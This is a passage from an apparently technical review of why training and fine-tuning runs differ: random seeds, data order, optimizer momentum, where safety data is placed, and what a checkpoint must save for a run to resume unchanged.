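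More pretraining made these image networks steadier, but it had the opposite effect on some language models. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. The last checkpoint produced the largest barriers on two of five tasks. OLMo-1B, fine-tuned on school mathematics problems, also became less steady with more pretraining. So did a vision transformer that had received an extra round of training, which suggests that the difference is not simply between images and text.

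Kwok and colleagues suspect that long pretraining overfits a model to its pretraining data and makes it brittle, but their evidence is thin. They note that the last BERT checkpoint scored worse than earlier ones before fine-tuning, though all the scores on those two-way tasks were close to chance. After fine-tuning on QNLI, one of the two tasks with the largest barriers, the last checkpoint was the most accurate, at 91% against 84% for the first.

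Liu and colleagues ran a similar test while pretraining a language model with 77 million parameters. At step 2,000 they copied the model, changed one copy's weights by a factor of roughly 10⁻⁵, and trained both copies for 200 more steps on the same batches. The copies then disagreed on the most likely next token 35.7% of the time, and only 0.8% of their generated texts were identical, though the loss had barely changed. The same perturbation at step 4,000 had little effect. Much of the difference in effect between checkpoints tracked the learning rate, which correlated at 0.98 with the final gap between updates. Changing m or v instead of the weights had comparable effects. OLMo-1B was much steadier. After 1,000 steps, its copies disagreed on the most likely next token 2.3% of the time, and 64% of their generated texts were identical.

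Such changes may not show up in averages, because a model often gives two tokens nearly equal probability, and swapping which one ranks higher hardly affects the loss. On one set of 200 multiple-choice questions, the perturbation at step 2,000 changed 28 answers, but accuracy stayed at 56.0%.

### The case that the variation is harmless

If runs give different answers but are equally good on average, the variation may not matter. Jordan makes this case in a paper first posted as *Calibrated Chaos*. He trained the same CIFAR-10 classifier 60,000 times with different seeds. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points in test accuracy, and the standard deviation was 0.149 points. He then split the 10,000 test images in half. The top quarter of runs on one half did only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so their high scores were almost entirely luck with particular images.

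To estimate how much the runs differ on the whole distribution from which the test images come, Jordan subtracts the part that luck explains. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that get example i wrong, and n the number of test examples. Then, apart from a factor very close to 1,

true variance ≈ variance of test error − (1/n²) Σᵢ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

The subtracted sum is the variance that would arise if runs made their errors independently on each example. For the CIFAR-10 runs, the remaining standard deviation was 0.033 points. The formula works with any definition of an error. A team with several fine-tuned models could let εᵢ be the share of them that refuse prompt i, and estimate how much the models' overall tendency to refuse really differs.

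Jordan also argues that variation on a finite test set is inevitable. The argument starts from a property called class-wise calibration: among images that a given share of runs label "cat", the same share really are cats. Suppose there are only cats and dogs, and 70% of runs label each image in some group "cat". Then 70% of the group are cats, on which 30% of runs are wrong, and 30% are dogs, on which 70% of runs are wrong. The average error is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. The variance between runs on any one of these images is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, exactly half the error. The same ratio holds for every other share, which gives

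expected test variance = error/(2n) + (1 − 1/n) × true variance

With an error rate of 10% and 1,000 test examples, the standard deviation is therefore at least 0.7 percentage points, even if all runs are equally good on the full distribution. The formula closely predicted the variation in 511 two-class tasks that Jordan built from CIFAR-10. With more than two classes, he proves only a lower bound.

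The proof assumes that the test examples are independent draws from one distribution and that the runs are calibrated on it. Jordan calls it largely a mystery why neural networks are calibrated in this way. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021), which identified the property, reports that it held poorly for networks that differed only in data order. Their calibration error was 0.39, compared with 0.13 for networks whose training data and starting weights also differed. Fine-tuning runs usually share training data and starting weights, so they may be poorly calibrated too. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) reports that calibration also worsens as models disagree more, and on data unlike the training data.

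Where calibration holds, it makes variation inevitable, but that variation is harmless only if the true variance is small. Jordan's evidence that it is small is empirical, and he found exceptions. Networks trained for only four epochs had a true standard deviation of 0.52 points. He also fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases, and the true standard deviation was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 points for the larger one.

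Some fine-tuning runs are close to a threshold where the seed determines whether they succeed or fail. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes an experiment with Llama-2 in which 40% of the training labels were wrong. With one seed the model showed no harm, with another it lost 11%, and with a third it collapsed.

### Equal averages, different behaviour

The main objection to the harmlessness argument is that the resulting models may behave differently on unusual inputs. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data. An arbitrary choice such as the seed, rather than the data, can then determine how the model behaves on other inputs.

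Researchers trained an image classifier 50 times with different seeds. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test images but 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions. Accuracy on the ordinary images did not predict which models would do well on the pixelated ones. The researchers also fine-tuned ten models to detect eye disease, varying only the random starting values for fine-tuning. The models' performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set.

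Their language experiment is more relevant to alignment. They pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The resulting models all had test scores between 0.87 and 0.90. To measure how strongly each model associated professions with men or women, the researchers correlated its judgements with the share of women in each profession. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A developer looking only at test scores would have had no reason to prefer one of these models to another.

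Jordan's own results support the objection. He trained 1,000 classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and estimated a true standard deviation of 0.034 points on ordinary test images. On sketches of the same kinds of objects, the standard deviation was 0.257 points, which makes the variance 58 times as large. He accepts that the variation is harmless only on the distribution the models were trained on. Jailbreaks are written to fall outside the requests a model was trained to refuse, so his result offers little reassurance about them.

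### Why fine-tuned copies stay close, and whether the path matters

Fine-tuned copies of one base model usually stay close in weight space because they start at the same point and do not move far. Adam typically changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate per step. A thousand steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 can move a weight by up to roughly 0.01, so that weight can differ by at most about 0.02 between two runs. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) adds that the copies share a long training history and that large models have many more parameters than they need, which makes low-loss paths between copies more likely but does not guarantee them.

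*What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) found that image models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights stayed close together, shared a loss basin and made similar mistakes. Models trained from random weights did none of these things. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja and colleagues, 2022) found that fine-tuned copies of a language model, by contrast, could end in a small number of separate basins, and that copies in the same basin tended to generalise in similar ways to unfamiliar data.

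An Alignment Forum post, *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, builds on this finding. It defines training as path-dependent if irrelevant details, such as data order, change the outcome. Fine-tuned copies of BERT often end in different basins, while those of RoBERTa and T5, which had much longer pretraining, usually do not. The post's explanation is that long pretraining makes one set of features stand out, so every fine-tuning run uses it. After shorter pretraining, several sets work equally well on the training data, and each run adopts one by chance. Large language models see most of their data only once and their training stops well before convergence, so the author expects them to behave like BERT. If so, developers would have to inspect each fine-tuned model, because they could not tell from the training recipe how it generalises.

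The author wrote the post in about two hours and calls it speculative. Kwok and colleagues' later results are evidence against its explanation, since longer pretraining made OLMo-1B and some BERT runs less stable. The results show that the length of pretraining is a poor guide to whether fine-tuning is path-independent, but they do not show that it is.

The particular base model may matter more. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small transformers on synthetic statements about the positions of cities, varying only the seed. The models' pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, but after fine-tuning on a new task, their accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of cities ranged from 7% to 50%. They then fine-tuned seven of the models with 14 different data orders each. The order made little difference for models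 that generalised clearly well or clearly badly, but for borderline models, a change in the fine-tuning seed could noticeably improve or worsen the result.

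## Does the order of the training data matter?

Two runs that train on the same batches in different orders usually end with different weights, even if the hardware's arithmetic is deterministic. The size of the difference depends on the optimizer, the learning rate and, above all, whether the order is random or follows a pattern.

### Why order nearly cancels in plain gradient descent

Suppose a run takes one step on batch A and then one on batch B. Write gᴬ and gᴮ for the gradients of the two batches at the starting weights θ₀, and Hᴬ and Hᴮ for their Hessians. The step on A moves the weights by −ηgᴬ, so the gradient that the program then computes for B is no longer gᴮ but approximately gᴮ − ηHᴮgᴬ. The two possible orders therefore end at

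A then B: θ₀ − η(gᴬ + gᴮ) + η²Hᴮgᴬ

B then A: θ₀ − η(gᴬ + gᴮ) + η²Hᴬgᴮ

The terms in η are identical because each batch contributes its gradient once in either order. The endpoints differ only by η²(Hᴮgᴬ − Hᴬgᴮ), which is second order in the learning rate. The first-order terms also cancel for a longer list of batches, as long as the weights don't move far during training on them.

Suppose a model has a single weight, θ, that starts at 0. Batch A has the loss ½(θ − 1)², which is lowest at 1, and batch B has the loss ½(θ + 1)², which is lowest at −1. With a learning rate of 0.01, one gradient step on A and then one on B leaves the weight at −0.0001, while the reverse order leaves it at 0.0001. Each step is about 0.01 long, so the gap between the two results is about a fiftieth of a step. Halving the learning rate roughly halves the length of each step but cuts the gap to a quarter.

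### What momentum changes

Momentum replaces the gradient in each update with a running average of recent gradients, like the m in Adam. With β = 0.9:

mₜ = 0.9 mₜ₋₁ + 0.1 gₜ

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η mₜ

In a run of four steps with β = 0.9, the first gradient contributes to all four updates, with weights of 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and 0.0729, which add up to 0.344. The last gradient contributes only to the final update, with a weight of 0.1. In general, the gradient at step r of K has a total weight of 1 − β^(K−r+1), so the second and third gradients have total weights of 0.271 and 0.190.

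If the order is AABB, the A batches have a combined weight of 0.615 and the B batches 0.290. The order BBAA swaps these weights. The two endpoints therefore differ by 0.325 × η × (gᴬ − gᴮ), apart from second-order terms. In plain gradient descent every position has a weight of 1, so the first-order difference is zero.

*Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (Sweeney, 2026), a single-author preprint, proves a general version of this result that also covers AdamW. The effect is first order because the optimizer's memory lasts a fixed number of steps, whatever their size. With β = 0.9, a gradient fades over roughly ten steps, so lowering the learning rate shrinks the order effect only in proportion. If β rises as the learning rate falls, so that the memory covers the same distance of training, the effect becomes second order again. AdamW adds the average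 v and a correction for early steps, but the weights it places on gradients follow a similar pattern. Over 16 steps in the middle of a run, they fall from 0.815 for the first gradient to 0.100 for the last.

To test the prediction, Sweeney briefly trained Pythia-1B, an open language model, using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Sweeney then copied the complete training state and replayed the same 16 batches in many orders at several learning rates, with deterministic arithmetic. The variance between batch orders should scale with the square of the learning rate if the effect is first order in the learning rate, and with the fourth power if it is second order. The measured exponents were 2.00 for momentum, 1.83 for AdamW and 4.00 for plain gradient descent.

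### What happens as training continues

Much of the momentum gap is temporary. When the four steps end, the running average still contains most of each gradient, which later updates apply. If both runs continue with identical batches, the total weight of every earlier gradient approaches 1 and the gap shrinks by a tenth at each step. After four more steps the gap has fallen from 0.325 to 0.213, and after twenty it is 0.040. Meanwhile, though, the two runs have computed their gradients at slightly different model weights. That leaves a second-order difference, which can grow or shrink with the curvature, as a rounding difference can.

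This delayed delivery also limits what momentum can do over long blocks. If the first half of K batches come from A and the second half from B, swapping the halves changes the endpoint by

9 × (1 − 0.9^(K/2))² × η × (gᴬ − gᴮ)

The factor before η is 0.325 for blocks of 4 steps and 2.9 for blocks of 16, and it never exceeds 9, however long the blocks are. Sweeney's coefficients for AdamW level off in the same way. But the coefficients of the second-order terms keep growing, from 11.5 at 16 steps to about 15,000 at 256. Momentum therefore mainly adds noise from the last few dozen batches, and it can't be the main reason that reordering long blocks of data produces different models.

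A decaying learning rate makes a batch's position matter at first order even without momentum, because the optimizer multiplies each gradient by the learning rate at that step. Suppose the rate falls linearly to zero over 1,000 steps. It averages 75% of its peak in the first half and 25% in the second. If A fills the first half, A's batches get the equivalent of 375 steps at the peak rate and B's get 125. Swapping the halves changes the endpoint by 250 × η × (gᴬ − gᴮ), where η is now the peak rate. The corresponding coefficient for momentum is at most 9. The momentum effect nearly vanishes in such a run because the updates it would distort come at the end, when they are tiny.

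This calculation treats the gradients as constant, which is unrealistic over 1,000 steps. Early batches get larger updates, but more batches come after them that can undo those updates.

### How often one shuffle reverses a comparison

Researchers studied shuffling as a source of fine-tuning noise well before they had this explanation. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT 2,100 times on four language tasks. They used one seed for the data order and another for the starting weights of the new final layer. They tried 25 seeds of each kind on three small datasets and 15 of each on a larger one, and trained a model for every combination.

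On a paraphrase recognition task, the validation score (from 0 to 1) had a standard deviation of 0.061 across all runs. It was 0.058 across runs with the same starting weights and different data orders, and 0.059 across runs with the same order and different starting weights. Data order and starting weights affect the score about equally, but fixing either one removes almost none of the variation, which matches what Summers and Dinneen later found for image classifiers. Part of the variation comes from runs that failed to learn the task at all.

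Dodge and colleagues also report that some orders are better than others regardless of the starting weights. The evidence is strong for the larger dataset but weaker for the three small ones. For those, they compared the best and worst of 25 orders and found p-values between 0.003 and 0.011. Values that low are unsurprising for the most extreme of 300 possible pairs, even if order made no difference.

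Sweeney's newer, more practical test measures how often a researcher with one run of each recipe would pick the wrong one. Sweeney fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B with LoRA for 512 AdamW steps on two mixes of data. Mix A was half mathematics and half code, and mix B was 70% mathematics and 30% code. Each mix had 25 runs with different shuffles, and each run was scored by its loss on a fixed set of held-out text. Pairing every run of A with every run of B gives 625 comparisons. The last column of the table gives the share that contradicted the average over all shuffles.

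| Learning rate | Mean loss of A minus mean loss of B | Standard deviation between shuffles | Single-run comparisons reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | +0.00159 | 0.00111 | 16.5% |
| 0.0001 | +0.00083 | 0.00168 | 33.0% |
| 0.0002 | −0.00127 | 0.00422 | 43.7% |

At the highest learning rate, a comparison of single runs agreed with the average only slightly more often than chance. On average, A looked worse at the two lower rates and better at the highest. Even with 25 shuffles per side, the mean gap is less than two standard errors from zero at the middle and highest rates, so the percentages in those two rows measure disagreement with an average that is itself uncertain.

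Sweeney chose two mixes that were almost equally good, and one shuffle would rarely reverse a large difference between mixes. We also can't tell from the test whether momentum caused the noise, because second-order differences have time to grow over 512 steps too. The test measures loss, not refusals, which changed noticeably when Chang and colleagues reordered their last stage.

### When the order follows a pattern

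Random shuffles give a model a similar mixture of data at every stage, so the effects of individual swaps mostly cancel, but in a systematic order they add up. For example, suppose the one-weight model is trained with plain gradient descent on the same 1,000 batches in three different orders. After 500 steps on A followed by 500 on B, it ends at −0.987, almost exactly where B's loss is lowest. It ends at 0.987 in the opposite order and at −0.005 if the batches alternate. The effect of a single swap is second order and tiny, but after hundreds of steps in the same direction the weights are no longer near the point where the expansion started.

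Sweeney makes a similar argument for longer runs with momentum or AdamW. If the program reshuffles the data independently in each short window of training, order effects should accumulate like a random walk, growing about tenfold over 100 windows. If the same pattern recurs in every window, they can grow a hundredfold. Sweeney calculated these figures assuming that later training damps earlier differences, but didn't test them on a full run.

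Systematic order is often deliberate. A developer may run safety training before or after training on other skills, or present easy examples before hard ones. Order can also be systematic by accident, as when a program reads a file sorted by source without shuffling it, so the model trains on one source after another. A run that resumes incorrectly from a checkpoint can also repeat one part of the data and skip another.

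### Safety data first or last

In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on a safety task and a capability task in both orders, for all nine pairings of three tasks of each kind. The capability tasks were answering science and common-sense questions. The safety tasks were recognising toxic statements, answering questions written to expose social bias, and responding well to feedback about unsafe remarks. They trained for 100 steps per task on datasets of 2,261 examples each, and averaged the results over three seeds.

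In all nine pairings, the safety task lost more when trained first than the capability task did. Recency alone doesn't explain this difference, because it would hurt whichever task came first equally. On average, safety tasks lost 17.9 percentage points when a capability task followed, compared with 3.8 points for capability tasks followed by a safety task. The largest drop was on the bias questions, where accuracy fell from 98% to 51% after training on common-sense questions.

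Ung and colleagues suggest an explanation based on curvature. Near a minimum of the first task's loss, moving the weights by Δθ raises that loss by about ½ ΔθᵀHΔθ, so the same movement raises it more where the curvature is high. Two of the three safety tasks ended in sharper minima than the capability tasks, and curvature accounted for 85% of the variation in forgetting. With only six tasks, though, this could reflect another difference between them, such as the format of the answers. None of the tasks measured whether the model refuses harmful requests.

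Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, measured how task order affects safety. They used LoRA to fine-tune two safety-trained models on three harmless tasks, in all six possible orders. The tasks were completing code, summarising German text and answering science questions, with 5,000 examples each. The table shows how many of 240 harmful requests the final models complied with.

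| Order of the tasks | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1% | 5.8% |
| Science questions, summaries, code | 57.9% | 19.6% |
| Science questions, code, summaries | 62.5% | 27.9% |
| Summaries, science questions, code | 67.1% | 24.6% |
| Code, science questions, summaries | 73.8% | 33.8% |
| Summaries, code, science questions | 74.6% | 52.1% |
| Code, summaries, science questions | 76.2% | 43.3% |

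Every order made both models less safe, but the size of the effect varied across orders by 18 points for Mistral and 32 for Llama. Ordinary shuffling can't explain this spread, because when Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated one of the orders with three seeds, the standard deviation was only 1.3 points for Mistral and 2.5 for Llama. The orders that ended with science questions were the worst for both models. When the same questions came first, they raised Llama's compliance only to 10.4%, so a task that looks nearly harmless when tested on its own can do much more damage after other training. Each task had a new LoRA adapter, so momentum could not carry over from one task to the next.

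Mixing some safety data into every stage made the order matter much less. The researchers added 500 examples to each task: 350 harmful prompts with refusals, and 150 harmless prompts that look harmful, with helpful answers. They trained the model to give these responses and to keep its output scores close to the original model's. Across the six orders, final compliance then ranged only from 6.2% to 8.8% for Mistral and from 0.8% to 2.1% for Llama. The drawback was that Mistral refused 61.5% of a set of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, up from 13.0% before fine-tuning.

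Results so close to zero can't vary much with order, so part of the narrowing may be an artefact. Their test of the second objective alone, staying close to the original model's output scores, is more informative because Mistral still complied with 46.7% of harmful requests on average. The standard deviation across three orders was 3.8 points, compared with 10.1 without the safety data. Mistral refused only 18.1% of the harmless requests.

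### Safety data before post-training

A developer can also move safety training to an earlier phase. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained base models on about 200 million tokens of safety and general reasoning together, before any post-training. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, this cut the success rate of harmful requests from 25.4% to 4.9%. The models largely kept this safety through later SFT and reinforcement learning on general data alone, while models without the extra phase lost more. The experiment doesn't show that placing the same examples earlier protects them, because the extra phase also changed the amount and form of the data, including written reasoning about consequences. Those changes may explain why the result seems to contradict the finding that later training erases earlier safety data.

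Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied the position more directly. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and introduced safety data from the start, after 20% of the tokens or after 60%. The data included refusals, rewritten harmful texts and, in one version, markers that flag harmful content. With ordinary text generation, the base models were safest when the data was introduced after 20% or 60% of the tokens, and after further fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at around 20% gave the best results. With a generation method that uses the markers to discard risky continuations, introducing the data from the start was best.

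An earlier start also means more safety data in total. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that more data didn't consistently make the models safer, so timing probably has an effect of its own. Their error bars for ordinary text generation come from sampling answers repeatedly, not from repeating the pretraining, so some of the differences between start times could be due to variation between pretraining runs.

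Order within a single safety stage may matter as well. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, sorted DPO pairs from easy to hard, based on whether the untrained model's own answer was closer to the safe or the unsafe one. On prompts from outside the training set, their method produced 13.6 percentage points fewer harmful responses than DPO with random shuffling, across three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters and three seeds each. The method also divides training into three stages and, after each one, replaces the reference model against which DPO measures progress. Within a stage, it draws easy examples more often, so order may account for only part of the 13.6-point difference.

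### The best position depends on the learning rate

Developers often save their most valuable data for the end of training, so that later training can't overwrite what the model learns from it. But if the learning rate is close to zero by then, the model learns little from that data. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, tested this trade-off by pretraining ten models of 610 million parameters. Each model trained on 50 billion tokens, with the same 5 billion tokens of code-rich text placed in a different tenth of the run. When the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of the steps, the best place for the code-rich text was just before the drop.

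Part of the explanation is weight decay, which in AdamW shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With λ for its strength, the contribution of update i to the final weights is proportional to

cᵢ = ηᵢ λ × (1 − ηᵢ₊₁λ) × (1 − ηᵢ₊₂λ) × … × (1 − η_Tλ)

where T is the last step. Late updates count for little because ηᵢ is small, and early ones because many later steps have shrunk them. Bergsma and colleagues found that they also had to discount early data further, since its gradients become outdated as the model changes. In fine-tuning, weight decay usually has little time to act. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and λ = 0.1, it needs about a million steps to shrink an update substantially, so the coefficients mostly follow the learning rate.

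The learning rate schedule can change which data order is best. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports more than 250 training runs. In many of them, a model with 630 million parameters trained first on web text and then on fixed amounts of web text and mathematics. At a constant learning rate, the model reached the lowest loss on mathematics when all the mathematics came at the end. When the rate decayed throughout the second phase, the model did better if the mathematics started earlier and alternated with web text. The best results came from keeping the rate high after the mathematics began and lowering it only near the end.

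These experiments measured the loss on code and mathematics, not refusals, but the mechanism does not depend on the subject of the data. A finding that refusal examples work best at the end of fine-tuning may therefore hold only for the learning-rate schedule it was tested with.

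## What must a checkpoint save for a run to resume unchanged?

A checkpoint must save everything the next update depends on, which is much more than the model's weights. If the program restores all of it, the run continues as though it had never stopped. The run usually continues even if a piece is missing, but with different updates.

### How often runs stop

Most published figures come from pretraining on large clusters. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers the training of a 102-billion-parameter model on 60 servers with eight GPUs each. Runs ended abnormally 23 times in 1,294 hours of training, or about once every 56 hours, though operators caused some of these stops. On average, each stop erased 0.98 hours of training because the run had to restart from the last checkpoint. Loading the checkpoint and data took another half hour.

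Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that a job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. With eight GPUs per server, that is about nine interruptions a day for the whole job. Hardware caused 78% of them. For a job on 100,000 GPUs, the researchers estimate a failure every 18 minutes.

Fine-tuning usually needs far fewer machines. If interruptions are proportional to the number of servers, a job on one server would stop about once every 140 days at Lablup's rate and once every 435 days at Meta's. Small fine-tuning runs are therefore more likely to stop because of preemption or a time limit than broken hardware.

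Saving more often reduces the lost work but takes time itself. If a save takes δ, the checkpoints are T apart and stops are M apart on average, the share of time lost is roughly

δ/T + T/(2M)

The share of time lost to saving checkpoints and redoing work after failures is lowest when the interval between saves is T = √(2δM), where δ is the time per save and M is the mean time between failures. Lablup estimated 18 seconds per save in the main phase, which makes the best interval about 45 minutes. The actual interval was 2.2 hours, so the loss was 2.2% instead of 1.3%.

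A program can also save when it receives a warning that the cluster is about to stop it. Hugging Face's widely used Trainer has this option. According to its guide, *Trainer features*, the 30 seconds that Kubernetes, a common cluster manager, allows by default is typically too short for larger models. If the time runs out, an incomplete checkpoint remains on disk with a marker file beside it. The Trainer does not look for that file when it resumes, so users have to check for it.

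### What the state contains

| Part of the state | What it does | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and their high-precision copies | Hold what the model has learned, including changes too small for a 16-bit format | Rounding discards the small changes |
| Adam's averages m and v | Set the direction and size of each weight's update | The first updates can be much too large |
| Adam's step count | Sets the correction for early steps | Updates can be much too small |
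| Learning-rate schedule | Gives the learning rate at each step | Warm-up repeats, or the rate falls at the wrong time |
| Loss scaler | Keeps small gradients from becoming zero in fp16 | The program may skip several updates |
| Random generators on every GPU | Choose dropout patterns, added noise and sampled words | The draws differ from those of an uninterrupted run |
| Data position | Determines the next example | The run repeats or skips examples |

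Gradients are not on the list because programs normally save between updates, when the optimizer has already used them.

The high-precision copies matter because fine-tuning updates are small. A bf16 weight near 0.02 can only change in steps of about 0.00012, so adding 0.000005 leaves it unchanged. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang et al., 2026), a paper on Amazon's system for checking training runs, reports that when AdamW updated bf16 weights directly at a learning rate of 0.000005, 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed at a step did not.

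Training programs usually keep an fp32 copy of each weight, update that copy, and round it to bf16 for the forward pass. A checkpoint with only the bf16 weights loses the difference between the two, including small updates that have built up in the fp32 copy without yet changing the bf16 value. For a weight near 0.02, this difference can be as large as 0.00006, or about twelve updates of 0.000005.

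People leave state out of a checkpoint mainly to save storage. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the fp32 weights and the optimizer's moment estimates, m and v, take up 84 gigabytes, while the bf16 weights alone take up 14. The bf16 file is enough for generating text, so it is easy to mistake for a complete checkpoint.

The learning-rate schedule often has a step counter separate from Adam's. Suppose the rate falls linearly from its peak to zero over 1,000 steps and the run stops after 600. The remaining 400 steps should average 20% of the peak rate. If the schedule's counter restarts at zero, they average 80%, so the last part of the data has about four times the influence it should have.

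Loss scaling is necessary mainly with fp16, a 16-bit format in which very small gradients become zero. The program multiplies the loss by a large factor before the backward pass and divides the gradients by it afterwards. If a gradient overflows, the program skips the update and halves the factor. A run that had settled on a factor of 4,096 and restarts at 65,536 may skip four updates before the factor returns to 4,096. Runs in bf16 usually don't use a loss scaler, because bf16 covers about the same range as fp32.

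Every GPU has its own random generator, so a checkpoint must save the state of each one. If a program restored the first GPU's state on all of them, dropout would switch off the same units on every GPU, even though each processes different examples. The Trainer's NEFTune option also uses these generators to add random noise to the model's input during fine-tuning.

Some methods require a checkpoint to save more. In *CropCop*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) fine-tuned an image model to recognise plant diseases and kept a running average of its weights, which a checkpoint would also need. They could not report AdamW's β₁, β₂ and ε because the training notebook hadn't explicitly preserved them. In reinforcement learning, a run may stop with unfinished rollouts, which would also need to be saved.

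DPO also needs the reference model from the start of the stage. If a resumed program used the partly trained weights as the reference, it would optimize a different objective. The loss would also jump back to 0.69, its value at the start of any DPO run, because the model and its reference would be identical again.

### Why a pause changes nothing if the state is complete

In *When Is Availability-Aware Training Worth It?*, Mitra (2026) studied training on machines that lose power on a known schedule, such as satellites passing through the Earth's shadow. The paper's central proposition is that a pause doesn't change the sequence of weights if the program preserves the full state and advances the learning-rate schedule only while training. The one qualification is that the order of the data must also stay the same.

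The proof is short. Write sₜ for the complete state after step t, bₜ for the next batch, and F for the computation that makes up one training step:

sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, bₜ)

No updates happen during a pause. If the restored state is exactly sₜ and the next batch is bₜ, the next state is sₜ₊₁, as it would have been without the pause. The same reasoning applies to every later step.

Both conditions can fail in practice. Mitra's image experiments created a new data iterator after every pause, so the resumed run received its batches in a different order. The proof also assumes that F always returns the same result for the same inputs. Nondeterministic kernels violate this assumption, so a correctly resumed run can drift away from an uninterrupted one, just as two uninterrupted runs with the same seed do.

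The clearest test trained a small GPT-2-style model with AdamW for 1,500 steps, with five seeds. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, averaged 24.863 with or without pauses. When the program discarded m and v at each pause and warmed up the learning rate again, perplexity rose to 25.609 with frequent short pauses and 25.211 with long ones. The larger increase corresponds to a rise of only 0.03 in the loss.

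The image results are less conclusive. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 reached 88.07% accuracy without interruptions and 87.34% with pauses and full preservation. Mitra attributes the difference to data order. But each average comes from three runs, and the same method averaged 87.84% in a second table, where it has a different name. The results are too noisy to tell whether the pauses reduced accuracy.

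An earlier draft of the paper reported that a method for repairing the optimizer after a pause recovered 60% to 82% of the lost accuracy. Mitra withdrew this claim. The comparison run had advanced its learning-rate schedule according to elapsed real time, so the rate kept falling while the machine was idle. The method had no advantage over a run with a correct schedule.

Some large training systems deliberately give up unchanged resumption. In the system that Salpekar and colleagues describe, when one group of GPUs fails, the others keep training while it restarts, so some updates use less data than planned and the final weights depend on when machines fail. They estimate that this raises the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80% at about 100,000 GPUs. In tests on 256 GPUs, it caused some variation during training but no significant change in final quality.

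### Three faulty resumes with AdamW

If a program restores only part of AdamW's state, the size of the error depends on which part is missing. With β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and a constant gradient g, m is close to g and v is close to g² after several thousand steps. The early-step correction has almost disappeared by then, so the size of each update is about η, the learning rate.

Suppose the program loses the averages but keeps the step count. At the next step, m = 0.1g and v = 0.001g². Because the step count is high, Adam does not correct for the empty averages, and the size of the update is

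η × 0.1 / √0.001 ≈ 3.2η

Now suppose the program keeps the averages but resets the count. Adam treats the next step as the first one and divides m by 0.1 and v by 0.001, although both averages are already full. The result is

η × (1/0.1) / √(1/0.001) ≈ 0.32η

If both are reset, the correction matches the empty averages and the update has its normal size, η.

The largest update comes some steps after the first, because m reaches its usual level within a few dozen steps while v takes thousands. The table gives the size of later updates as a multiple of the normal size.

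| What the program restores | 1st update | 12th update | 100th update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step count only | 3.2 | 6.6 | 3.2 |
| Averages only | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Restoring only the step count makes the weight move about 4.7 times as far as it should over the first 100 steps, while restoring only the averages makes it move less than a quarter as far as it should. Gradient clipping, which scales down unusually large gradients, doesn't prevent the oversized first update because the gradient's size cancels out when the update is calculated.

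These errors are smaller early in a run, while v is still building up from zero. If a run stops after 200 steps and resumes without the averages, the first update is about 1.35 times its normal size and the twelfth is 2.9 times its normal size. If it resumes without the step count instead, the first update is about 0.74 times its normal size. Many fine-tuning runs are short enough for this to matter.

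Resetting both averages is harmless in this example because the gradient never changes, but real gradients vary from batch to batch. Suppose a weight's gradient is 1.1 on half the batches and −0.9 on the other half. With full averages, m stays around 0.1 and √v is about 1, so the average update is a tenth of the learning rate. After a full reset, the first update is the whole learning rate, in a direction set by the first batch alone. New runs limit this problem with warm-up, but a resumed run that has restored its schedule is already past warm-up and takes that first step at the full rate.

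### Checking a resume bit by bit

People usually check a resumed run by seeing whether its loss curve continues smoothly. *Checkmate* (2025), which presents a system for saving checkpoints without slowing down training, stopped a run at every second step and restored it each time, and the loss curve matched that of an uninterrupted run. It also compared the weights and optimizer state with the copies kept for recovery, and they agreed to eight decimal places. For Adam, this would be a weak test of v, the running average of squared gradients. If a gradient is typically about 10⁻⁵, its entry in v is about 10⁻¹⁰, which is all zeros to eight decimal places.

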